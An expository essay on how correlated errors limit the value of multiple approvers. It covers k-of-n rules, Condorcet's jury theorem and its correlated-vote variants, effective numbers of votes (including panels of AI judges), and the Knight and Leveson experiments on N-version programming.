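# Correlated Errors among Approvers and the Limits of Redundant Human Judgment

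## How much should a second or third approver add?

Many organisations require several people to approve a consequential act, usually because a second person may catch the first one's mistake. How often that happens depends on whether the two make mistakes on the same proposals. Two approvers who each pass one harmful proposal in twenty will both pass about one in four hundred if their errors are independent, but one in twenty if they always make the same errors, and the two arrangements look the same from outside.

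### Threshold rules

An approver is a person whose consent counts towards allowing an act. A threshold rule, or k-of-n rule, allows the act when at least k of n approvers consent. When k equals n, the rule requires unanimity.

Banks use a two-person check for payments and call it dual control. First National Bank Alaska explains in *What is dual control?* that "a second, independent user must confirm and release the transaction", and that no user may both initiate and approve it. The National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions in the United States, gives its examiners similar guidance in *Wire Transfer Internal Controls*. Different employees should initiate a wire transfer, approve it and reconcile it with the records afterwards, though a credit union with few staff may ask a board member to approve it. "Independent" here means that a different person approves the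 payment, and neither rule covers what the two people look at before they decide.

Cryptography is the other everyday case. Whoever controls the secret key behind a digital signature can sign. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019), a bulletin of the US standards agency NIST, gives an example in which an attacker compromises a bank employee who signs off high-value transactions alone. A threshold scheme divides the key among several key holders so that no one person has all of it. In the bulletin's toy version, a dealer shares a secret among five friends by drawing a random curve whose height at zero is the secret, then giving each friend one other point on the curve. Any three points determine this kind of curve, so three friends can recover the secret, but two learn nothing about it. NIST describes the aim as "preventing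 any operator from being a critical point of failure".

Brandão and colleagues warn that the k-of-n property alone does not make a scheme more secure than an ordinary key, mainly because the added machinery gives attackers more to attack. There is also a human limitation. When a scheme requires three signers, the mathematics prevents two holders from signing without a third, but it does not ensure that the three who sign understand what they are signing.

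How much another approver adds matters most when the approved action cannot be undone. A bank can sometimes recall a mistaken payment. Companies and governments now also decide how much an AI system may do without asking anyone, and that authority may be hard to take back once other systems and people's work depend on it.

### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

An approver can err in two ways. A wrong approval is consent to a harmful proposal, and a wrong refusal blocks a sound one. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how a threshold rule turns the errors of individuals into errors of the group. If each of n approvers consents to a certain kind of proposal with probability p, and each decides independently of the others, the proposal goes ahead with probability

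$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

The sum runs over every number of consents that meets the threshold, and the bracketed term counts the ways of choosing which j approvers consent. If each approver passes 5% of harmful proposals and refuses 5% of sound ones, the formula gives the following results.

| Rule | Harmful proposals that go ahead | Sound proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
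| One approver | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

Sah and Stiglitz show that, for a group of fixed size, a higher approval threshold reduces wrong approvals only by increasing wrong refusals. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) shows that requiring two people to approve a proposal squares its chance of acceptance, whether it is good or bad. For example, a bad proposal's chance falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and a good proposal's chance falls from 0.95 to about 0.90.

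Whether to require unanimity depends on the stakes and on how common harmful proposals are. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 stops about 71 more of every 10,000 harmful proposals but blocks about 1,354 more of every 10,000 sound ones, about 19 times as many. If harmful and sound proposals are equally common, unanimity is worthwhile only when a harmful one does at least 19 times as much damage as a sound one does good. If one proposal in a hundred is harmful, the damage has to be nearly 1,900 times as great. An irreversible act may well be that harmful, but a routine invoice will not be.

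### Three approvers with a shared blind spot

Every figure so far assumes independence, meaning that among harmful proposals, one approver's error does not change the chance that another errs, and likewise among sound ones. The two kinds of proposal are treated separately because competent approvers agree on most proposals by both being right, so a high rate of agreement is no sign that they share mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical argument for trusting majorities, also assumes independence.

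Approvers' errors are not independent when they share a common cause, such as the same briefing, screen or training course. Suppose three people approve large payments, and someone has entered the wrong exchange rate in the spreadsheet they all use. Each may check the arithmetic carefully and separately, and still reach the same wrong answer.

To see how much this costs, keep the approvers who each pass 5% of harmful proposals and require unanimity. If their errors are independent, all three pass 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of the harmful proposals, which is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. Now change one thing. Let 2% of harmful proposals fool everybody, and let each approver err independently on 3.06% of the rest. Each approver still errs 5% of the time, because 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306 is 0.05. But all three now pass

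$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.0306^{3} \approx 0.0200$$

or 2.0%, about 160 times as many as before. The 2% is a blind spot: a set of harmful proposals that an approver, or everyone of that kind, will almost certainly pass. The next table gives the number of harmful proposals, out of 10,000, that get past groups of different sizes.

| Approvers, all of whom must consent | Independent errors | 2% blind spot in common |
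|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 25 | 209 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 200.3 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 200.0 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 200.0 |

A second approver is still worth adding, catching 58% of the harmful proposals that the first one passes, compared with 95% if their errors were independent. A third catches 4% of the harmful proposals that the first two pass. Approvers beyond the third add no measurable benefit, and each can still refuse a sound proposal.

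A manager who audited the three approvers one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each has the same record as the independent approvers. Training them to make fewer individual mistakes would also help little. If it halved each person's separate slips, from 3.06% to 1.53% of the proposals outside the blind spot, all three would still pass 2.0% of the harmful proposals. Halving the blind spot instead would reduce that to 1.0%.

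The blind spot also weakens the case for requiring unanimity. These approvers let through 227 harmful proposals in 10,000 under a 2-of-3 rule and 200 under unanimity, so the stricter rule stops only 27 more, compared with 71 when their errors were independent. If their refusals of sound proposals remain independent, and harmful and sound proposals are equally common, unanimity is the better rule only when a harmful proposal does at least about 51 times as much damage as a sound one does good, up from 19 times. Approvers can also share mistaken reasons for refusing sound proposals, which makes unanimity block fewer of them. If all three refused the same 2% of sound proposals, with each approver's overall refusal rate unchanged, unanimity would block 10.7% of sound proposals instead of 14.3%, and the required ratio would be about 32, still above the 19 for fully independent errors.

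### The effective number of votes

Error correlation puts a number on the dependence between two approvers. Write down each one's record over the same harmful proposals, with a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct refusal, and compute the ordinary correlation between the two columns. The result is 0 under independence and 1 when the two always err together. For two approvers with the same error rate e who err together at rate b, the calculation is

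$$r = \frac{b - e^{2}}{e(1-e)}$$

In the running example, any two approvers err together on 2.09% of harmful proposals, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent, so r = (0.0209 − 0.0025) / 0.0475, or about 0.39. This value is plausible. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a mean of 0.39 among nine AI models labelling the same pairs of sentences, though those models erred far more often than 5% of the time.

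A standard formula turns such a correlation into an effective number of votes, the number of independent approvers who would carry as much information as the actual group:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

If n people each estimate some quantity, with errors of equal variance and the same correlation r between every pair, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if their errors were independent. Dividing n by that factor gives the size of the independent group whose average would be just as precise. Leslie Kish used the same factor in 1965 for sample surveys, where, as Lynn and Gabler explain, it measures how much clustering inflates the variance of a result. People who live close together tend to give similar answers, so a hundred interviews in one village give less information than a hundred spread over a country. Kish proposed the formula on intuition.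 Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri later derived it from a statistical model in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (1999).

For three approvers with a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives 1.7 effective votes, and for ten it gives 2.2. However many approvers join, the number never rises above 1/r, which is about 2.6 here. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit in a different way for equally correlated experts who each state a probability. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown a more general result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. For sources whose estimation errors follow a joint distribution, chiefly the normal one, they found that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on that number "tend to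 be remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, explained geometrically why an additional correlated expert usually adds very little. They also found that Clemen and Winkler's formula yields bizarre results as the experts' errors become nearly identical, so it needs care when dependence is strongest.

The effective number measures the precision of a pooled judgment. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies it to a panel of ten AI judges. With a mean error correlation of 0.21, the ten are worth 3.5 independent judges, and a statistical test that counts all their votes as separate evidence understates the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85. On one set of 1,000 votes, that mistake raised a test statistic from 1.52 to 2.03, past the conventional 1.96 threshold for significance.

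### What the effective number leaves out

An organisation that requires unanimity cares less about the precision of an average than about the chance that all approvers err at once, and the effective number of votes does not give that chance. In the example, three approvers jointly pass 2.0% of harmful proposals, and so do ten. Raising each approver's 5% error rate to the power of the effective number of votes underestimates this, giving about 0.6% for three approvers with 1.7 effective votes and 0.13% for ten approvers.

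The shortcut fails because pairwise correlations do not determine how often all three approvers err together. For example, out of 10,000 harmful proposals, 209 might fool only the treasurer and the auditor, 209 only the auditor and the lawyer, and 209 only the lawyer and the treasurer, while each of the three errs alone on another 82. Each approver then errs on 500 proposals, or 5%. Each pair errs together on 209, so every pairwise correlation is 0.39 and the effective number is again 1.7. Yet no proposal fools all three, so requiring unanimity stops every one. This could happen if each pair relied on a source that the third person did not use. A 2-of-3 rule, however, would let through 627 harmful proposals, more than the 500 that any one approver would have passed alone. The trio with the common blind spot has the same error rates and correlations, but the threshold that is safer for one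 trio is useless or harmful for the other.

In simulations, advisers can all be wrong together far more often than independent advisers would be, even without a blind spot. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) models 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time, whose answers depend partly on a hidden factor common to all of them. Independent advisers would all be wrong about 5 times in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden variables that drive the answers (which differs from the correlation between the errors), all 14 are wrong about 5 times in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, all 14 are wrong about 150 times in 10,000.

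In that model no question is certain to fool everyone, so each added adviser keeps lowering the chance of a unanimous error, though slowly. But in the running example, the chance never falls below 2%. The two kinds of group can have the same error rates and effective number of votes. To tell them apart, someone has to find out whether there are harmful proposals that every approver would pass.

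## What does Condorcet's jury theorem promise, and what does it assume?

Ten approvers with a common blind spot can be no safer than three, yet Condorcet's jury theorem is a well-known mathematical argument that large groups are almost always right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published it in 1785. Laplace proved it formally in 1812, and Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012, *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*).

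### Two premises and two conclusions

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that decides by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that voters are competent, meaning that each is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. It also assumes that they are independent, meaning that, given the correct answer, learning whether some voters were right does not change the chance that another is right. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows through odd sizes, which rule out ties, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

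If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right with probability 0.784, a majority of eleven with probability 0.922, and a majority of 101 with probability above 0.9999. In a large enough group, the majority is almost certainly right even if each voter is only slightly better than a coin toss. Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would have a correct majority with probability 0.99999999987.

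Larger groups do better because two extra voters can change the result only when the existing group is one vote away from changing sides. Start with a single voter who is right 70% of the time. Two newcomers rescue the decision if the first voter is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147. They spoil it if the first voter is right and both of them are wrong, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063. The difference, 0.084, raises accuracy from 0.7 to 0.784. In general, going from n − 2 voters to n changes the majority's accuracy by

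$$(p-q)\binom{n-2}{\frac{n-1}{2}}(pq)^{\frac{n-1}{2}}, \qquad q = 1-p$$

which is positive whenever p is above one half. The second conclusion comes from the law of large numbers. In a very large group the share of correct votes settles close to p, and since p is above one half, that share is almost certainly a majority.

Multiplying the probabilities in these calculations is valid only if the voters' errors are independent. If the two newcomers tend to be wrong whenever the first voter is wrong, they correct the decision less than 14.7% of the time.

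### What independence requires

Voters who don't influence each other can still fail to be independent in the sense the theorem requires. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) distinguishes causal independence, where no opinion affects another, from probabilistic independence, where one opinion gives no information about another. A secret ballot can achieve causal independence, but the theorem needs probabilistic independence. Suppose sunny weather inclines jurors to see the good in a defendant. An observer who already knows that the defendant is innocent can still learn from the first juror's vote to acquit that the day is probably sunny, and so that the second juror is probably inclined to acquit too, even if the jurors have never met.

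Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, state the independence assumption as an exact condition. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Flu, for example, causes both a sore throat and a fever. The two symptoms tend to occur together, but if flu is their only common cause, they are independent among people who have flu and among people who do not. The classical theorem requires the state of the world, meaning the fact that makes one answer correct, to be the latest common cause of all the votes, so the voters can share no cause that lies between that fact and their decisions.

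Jurors could come close to independence if each saw the crime scene from a different angle and found a separate piece of evidence. The jury would need an endless supply of such evidence to reach certainty. Ordinary jurors all review the same evidence, and the law usually forbids them to use anything else. Dietrich and List think many committees and expert panels are in the same position. So are approvers who all read the same file.

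### When every voter sees the same evidence

In Dietrich and List's model, the state of the world affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. Voters are independent given the evidence, so each makes separate mistakes in interpreting it. Whatever the evidence, each voter has a better than even chance of reaching the verdict that an ideal observer would reach from it. But the ideal observer can be wrong too. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene and that person has no alibi, the ideal observer may conclude that the person is guilty. Dietrich and List call such evidence misleading.

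They prove that, as the jury grows, its majority almost certainly agrees with the ideal observer, so its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors corrects mistakes in interpreting the evidence but not flaws in the evidence itself.

Suppose the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases, and each voter interprets it as the ideal observer would 75% of the time. A single voter is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, the same accuracy as in the classical example. The second term covers voters who misread misleading evidence and so reach the right answer by accident.

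| Voters | Majority correct, independent votes | Majority correct, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.775 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.873 |
| 101 | above 0.9999 | 0.900 |

Three voters lose very little accuracy by sharing their evidence, but a group of 101 goes from almost never being wrong to being wrong in one case out of ten. This happens even though the error correlation between any two voters is only about 0.11, well below the 0.39 of the approvers in the running example.

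Dietrich and List explain why independence fails by imagining an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". The observer will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to err too. In the example here, a voter errs 30% of the time. That chance rises to 37.5% if one other voter has erred, to 50% if two have, and to almost 75% if ten have, which is the error rate when the evidence is misleading.

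The shared-evidence model also limits how much a unanimous vote can prove. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and a court convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds 95%. If the evidence is misleading 10% of the time in either direction, a unanimous guilty vote raises that probability to at most 90%. Dietrich and List remark that even a unanimous jury of ten million people could not then justify a conviction.

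### Large groups that are fallible but better than small ones

Common evidence is only one of the things that can make voters err together. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and prevents them from communicating with each other. The economists may still be wrong together because they all use the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are. They may also all rely on the same theoretical assumption, such as a low correlation between the prices of certain financial contracts. Even weather that gives them all headaches could lead them to err together.

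Dietrich and Spiekermann solve this by changing what the independence premise is conditional on. They define the decision problem as the correct answer together with every circumstance that affects more than one voter, and they assume that votes are independent given that problem. They justify this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that things that do not affect one another become independent once their common causes are held constant. The economists' remaining errors, such as one person misreading a chart, are then independent of one another.

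Competence now has to be judged one problem at a time. An economist who is usually right may still be usually wrong about a particular kind of crisis. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which half of all problems are easy and half are difficult. Every voter is right with probability 0.99 on an easy problem and 0.49 on a difficult one, so a single voter is right 74% of the time overall and appears competent. But as the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% on easy problems and 0% on difficult ones, so its overall accuracy falls towards 50%. With 1,001 voters it is about 63%, which is worse than a single voter's.

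According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Dietrich pointed out in 2008 that a description of the problem that justifies one of the classical premises undermines the other. Independence is plausible only if the description includes all the common causes. Competence above one half on every problem is plausible only if the description includes very little, because a full description will pick out some cases in which the evidence misleads everyone.

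Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid this problem by weakening the competence premise. Voters may do worse than a coin flip on some problems, but an accuracy of 0.6 must be at least as likely as 0.4, 0.8 at least as likely as 0.2, and so on for every pair equally far from 0.5. The example with 0.99 and 0.49 breaks this rule because it has many problems with accuracy 0.49 and none with 0.51.

With the two revised premises, they prove that a larger group's majority vote is at least as accurate as a smaller group's, and nearly always more accurate. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy, meaning that each voter is more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which voters are as likely right as wrong. This limit can be well short of certainty. If 80% of problems are easy and 20% are difficult, even a very large group of advisers is right only about 80%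 of the time. The shared-evidence example fits this theorem, because voters are right with probability 0.75 on nine problems out of ten and 0.25 on the tenth.

The approvers with the blind spot also face difficult problems, which are the 2% of harmful proposals that fool everybody. A variant of the theorem allows problems on which everyone is certain to be wrong. As more of these approvers decide by majority vote, the share of harmful proposals they stop approaches 98% but never exceeds it.

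In the classical theorem, a large enough group can be reliable even if each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. In the revised theorem, the share of problems that voters find easy limits the group's accuracy, so a group's designer can raise that limit with better training or information, but not by adding people. The revision also makes discussion easier to assess. In the classical theorem, discussion makes voters more competent but less independent, and the net effect is uncertain. Dietrich and Spiekermann treat discussion as part of the decision problem, so it helps to the extent that it turns difficult problems into easy ones.

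This moves shared errors from the independence premise to the competence premise, where they appear as difficult problems, but it does not make them any rarer. The theorem gives no way to find out how many difficult problems there are. It also assumes equally competent voters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes unequal competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups do better. If one expert is right 95% of the time and two colleagues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right about 89% of the time even when their errors are independent, so the expert does better alone.

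### Correlated votes

Other authors ask how much correlation the theorem can tolerate. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) reports Krishna Ladha's 1992 finding that both of Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between votes stays below a certain limit, which falls as the jury grows. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves something similar for a broad class of voting rules. A large group still converges on the correct answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. Neither result helps when all the voters read the same file. In the example with 10% misleading evidence, the covariance between any two voters is 0.0225 however many voters join.

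Ladha's 1993 theorem assumes that voters are interchangeable, so that any three of them are as likely to be right together as any other three. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that their theorem implies a more general version of Ladha's. Berg, also in 1993, modelled votes cast in sequence, where each juror's chance of being right depends on all the earlier votes. A few early mistakes can make the group settle permanently on the wrong answer. Berg's model is closer to how many organisations collect approvals, with each approver seeing who has already signed.

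Kaniovski's own theorem gives a formula for the majority's accuracy when every voter is right with probability p and every pair of votes has the same correlation c:

$$M_n(p,c) = M_n(p,0) + c\,n(n-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p\right)\binom{n-2}{\frac{n-1}{2}}(pq)^{\frac{n-1}{2}}$$

The first term is the classical accuracy for independent votes. The second is negative whenever voters are competent and positively correlated. If each voter's accuracy is 0.7 and the correlation between votes is 0.2, three voters deciding by majority are right 73.4% of the time, seven 71.8%, and eleven 69.5%, which is worse than one voter alone. Kaniovski proves that enlarging a correlated jury can lower its accuracy up to a certain size, after which adding voters begins to raise it.

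That seems to contradict Dietrich and Spiekermann, in whose model larger groups never do worse. The results differ because the theories make different assumptions about errors that three or more voters make together. Pairwise correlations don't determine how often these errors occur, as the previous section showed, so Kaniovski's formula adds the assumption that all higher-order correlations are zero. He also proves that, for a different family of distributions, correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy.

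The choice can determine whether three approvers do better than one. Under a majority rule, the three approvers with the blind spot let through 227 harmful proposals in 10,000. With the same error rate and correlation, Kaniovski's formula gives about 570, which is more than the 500 that one approver would pass. Dietrich and Spiekermann's assumptions seem the better guide when the approvers' errors have an identifiable common cause, such as a briefing, because they derive the dependence from that cause. The other approach sets the higher-order terms to zero. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, acknowledge that this is a modelling assumption and that it allows only weak correlations in large groups, so they recommend the model for committees and expert groups more than for electorates.

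Their paper adds learning to the model. Jurors become more competent with practice, but they also come to agree with one another, which makes their errors more correlated. In the basic version, juries of three or five end up less accurate than a single person who learns alone, and only juries of seven or more can overtake that person. The result is mathematical and uses no data on real juries, but groups of approvers often have three to five members.

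### Voting thresholds that resist correlation

A voting rule that works equally well at any correlation would be valuable if correlation is hard to measure. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009), in *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes*, prove that such a rule exists for juries whose members are equally accurate and equally correlated. They call it the correlation-robust quota. In their model, a verdict counts as correct only if at least the required number of jurors vote for the correct answer. Positive correlation makes a correct verdict less likely when the required number is below this quota and more likely when it is above.

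In Kaniovski's distribution, the quota that makes a jury's accuracy independent of correlation is 1 + (n − 1)p correct votes. For five voters who are each right 75% of the time, that is exactly four, and the chance that at least four are right is 0.633. This robust rule makes the jury's accuracy certain, but that accuracy is well below the 0.75 of a single voter and the 0.896 of a majority of five independent voters. Kaniovski and Zaigraev warn that a jury may be less competent under the robust rule than under simple majority. They also find that a jury that must be unanimous is always less competent than a single juror.

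That last result concerns a jury that is correct only when everyone is right, so it does not condemn every rule that requires all key holders to consent. An approval rule treats sound and harmful proposals differently. Under a 3-of-3 rule, a sound proposal needs three correct votes to go ahead, while a single correct vote is enough to stop a harmful one. The number of correct votes required is above the robust quota for sound proposals and far below it for harmful ones. Correlation therefore lets through more sound proposals and more harmful ones, as it did in the running example when the approvers shared errors of both kinds.

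For approvers who are right 95% of the time, the robust quota is 2.9 correct votes out of three, or 4.8 out of five. An approval rule unaffected by correlated errors on harmful proposals would therefore have to let those proposals through unless practically every approver refused. Nobody would protect an irreversible act that way. A strict approval rule is necessarily sensitive to shared errors on harmful proposals, where errors do the most harm.

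### From juries to key holders

Condorcet's theorem treats wrong approvals and wrong refusals alike and decides by majority. Angere, Olsson and Genot simulated deliberating juries to compare different sizes and majorities, using a measure of value that allows for the asymmetries of jury voting. They advise against requiring more than a simple majority and find little benefit beyond 12 to 15 jurors. This advice is sensible when a wrong refusal does about as much harm as a wrong approval. It does not carry over to acts whose possible harm is dozens of times greater than their benefit, where unanimity can be justified even though it blocks some sound proposals.

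For the theorem to help against harmful proposals, the competence premise must hold for those proposals taken separately, meaning that approvers must be right about them more than half the time. When harmful proposals are rare, an approver can fail this condition and still be right about most proposals overall. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is harmful, and an approver consents to 99% of proposals regardless of their content. This approver is right about 98% of the time overall but stops only 1% of the harmful proposals. Three such approvers deciding by majority would do worse, stopping only 0.03% of the harmful proposals. Requiring all three to consent would stop about 3%.

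The theorem also assumes that people vote as they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror who reasons that her vote matters only if the others are evenly split, and who then votes against her own opinion because of what that split would imply. This reasoning is more tempting when approval must be unanimous, because a fifth approver's decision then matters only if the other four have consented. If all five are independent, each is right 70% of the time, and harmful and sound proposals are equally common, four consents against one private doubt make the odds about 13 to 1 that the proposal is sound. The fifth approver might reasonably sign. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone signs everything and the consents contain no information. There is good reason to doubt that many people calculate like this, and those who care about giving an honest opinion will not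 act on it. An approver who trusts the earlier signatures causes the same problem without any calculation.

Requiring one more approver's consent can never increase the share of harmful proposals that go ahead, even if approvers are neither competent nor independent, as long as the other approvers behave as before. But people in larger groups can feel less responsible and take less care, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

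The promise of infallibility fails for key holders as it does for juries, but in a different way. When approval must be unanimous, each added approver blocks more sound proposals as well as more harmful ones, so the useful measure is how many times more likely a sound proposal is to pass than a harmful one. The next table gives this ratio for the two groups compared earlier, each of whose members is right 70% of the time.

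| Approvers, all of whom must consent | Independent votes | Same evidence, misleading in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 69 | 8.7 |
| 10 | about 4,800 | 9.0 |

The ratio in the last column can never exceed 9, which is the 90% chance that the evidence is sound divided by the 10% chance that it is misleading. Five approvers already bring the ratio close to that limit. If one proposal in a hundred is harmful, at least about one in 890 of those that pass will be harmful, however many people approve them.

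Raising the limit requires new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares people who study the same information with doctors who each run a separate test on a patient. Each new test adds evidence, but another reader of the same result adds only another interpretation. Even separate tests may all fail if something in the patient's body makes them unreliable.

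## Do separately written programs fail independently?

In the 1980s software engineers tested whether separately written programs fail independently, under conditions that no group of human approvers could match. They were studying N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis of UCLA proposed in the late 1970s. Several people or teams write a program from the same specification of what it must do, without talking to each other. A computer then runs all the versions on every input and takes the majority answer. Avizienis conjectured that isolated programmers would rarely make the same mistakes, so the majority would nearly always be right.

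Programs suit such a test because an experimenter can run them on a million cases and check each answer against a trusted reference program, whereas few approvers would review even a thousand cases. The programmers have no contact with each other, so they meet the condition that Dietrich and Spiekermann call causal independence. The experiment tests whether their programs' failures are also probabilistically independent.

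### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) describes the best-known experiment. Graduate and senior undergraduate students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification and tested their own programs. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only if it handled 200 typical inputs correctly, and they used a different 200 for each program so that the screening would not filter out mistakes that several programs shared. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs, generated to resemble real use, and compared the results with a reference program's. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 true-or-false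 results was wrong.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, and the worst failed on about 9 in 1,000.

Knight and Leveson then worked out how often two or more programs would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance is

$$P_{m} = 1-\prod_{i}(1-p_i)-\sum_{i}p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j)$$

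If the 27 programs had failed independently, two or more of them should have failed on the same input about 126 times in a million inputs. The journal version of the paper, published in January 1986, reports 1,255 such joint failures, about ten times as many. The difference is 100.51 standard deviations, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. As many as eight programs failed on the same input.

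Majority voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for a vote among three, which is about 19 times lower before rounding. If three programs with a failure rate of 0.0007 failed independently, at least two would fail together on 3 × 0.0007² of inputs, or about 0.0000015, which is about 480 times lower than the rate for one program. The majority of the real programs therefore failed about 25 times as often as a majority of independent programs would have.

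### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the experiment as a test of their technique. Avizienis wrote that it measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He used the term N-version programming for a strict procedure with rules for keeping teams apart and answering their questions. The students in Virginia and Irvine each wrote a program alone as a class project during one term. In a later UCLA experiment on flight control, programmers worked in pairs for 12 weeks on a full-time salary. Joseph added that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for software on which lives depend.

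The critics also had their own evidence from the flight-control experiment, in which six teams each wrote the same program in a different language. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. Testing after acceptance found five more faults, again with one identical pair, and inspection of the code found another six, all different. Joseph also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority of the programs were wrong. If the wrong programs all give different answers, the computer can detect the disagreement and avoid acting on a false answer.

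Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong measure. A vote compares the outputs of programs, and two programs with different mistakes can fail on the same input. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code. A later count in *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) supports them, since no single fault appeared in more than four of the 27 programs, although as many as eight programs failed at once. The UCLA team had not published failure rates for the flight-control programs or tested whether their failures were independent.

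Knight and Leveson also rejected the complaint about quality. Their programs failed much less often than any UCLA programs for which failure rates existed. Kelly's had an average rate of 0.27, though he may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose. As for the use of students, one Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and that program's failures still coincided with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none. Knight and Leveson thought it reasonable to suppose that students make more random errors than professionals, in which case professionals might fail together more often. Neither side had data on this. Poor isolation does not explain the correlated failures, since some of the programmers worked 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other, and all of those failures involved programs from both universities.

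They answered Joseph's point about scoring by saying that a system also fails if it produces no output when it should. This is true of a flight controller that has to keep an aircraft in the air. Joseph's objection is stronger for an interlock that can safely do nothing.

The best answer to the critics came from another team's experiment, led by NASA, in which programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs from one specification, using a method close to the one used for UCLA's flight-control programs. The researchers ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. Kelly, one of the critics, was in the group that reached this conclusion.

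The critics were right that method matters. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and the avionics company Rockwell, which used a refined version of the UCLA procedure. After two rounds of acceptance testing, 11 of its 12 programs had no known faults. When most versions are perfect, a vote among three will usually include two perfect ones, so dependence between their failures hardly matters. That benefit comes from having fewer faults, however, and Bishop still found that dependent failures limited what voting could achieve. He concluded that independence of design faults "cannot be assumed".

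### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Dave Eckhardt, who led the NASA study, and Larry Lee had already published an explanation in 1985, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Their central idea is that some inputs are harder than others. Imagine all the programs that people might write from a given specification, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them that would fail on input x. Two programs written separately then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The chance of a joint failure on a random input is the average of this over all inputs:

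$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the square of the mean failure rate, which is what independence would give. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. Programs written by people who never meet will therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, because their authors find the same cases hard.

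In the running example, harmful proposals in the common blind spot have a difficulty of 1, and all the others have a difficulty of 0.0306. The variance in difficulty is 0.0184. Two approvers both pass 2.1% of harmful proposals, which is this variance plus the 0.0025 that independent errors would give. Variation in difficulty therefore accounts for almost nine-tenths of their joint errors.

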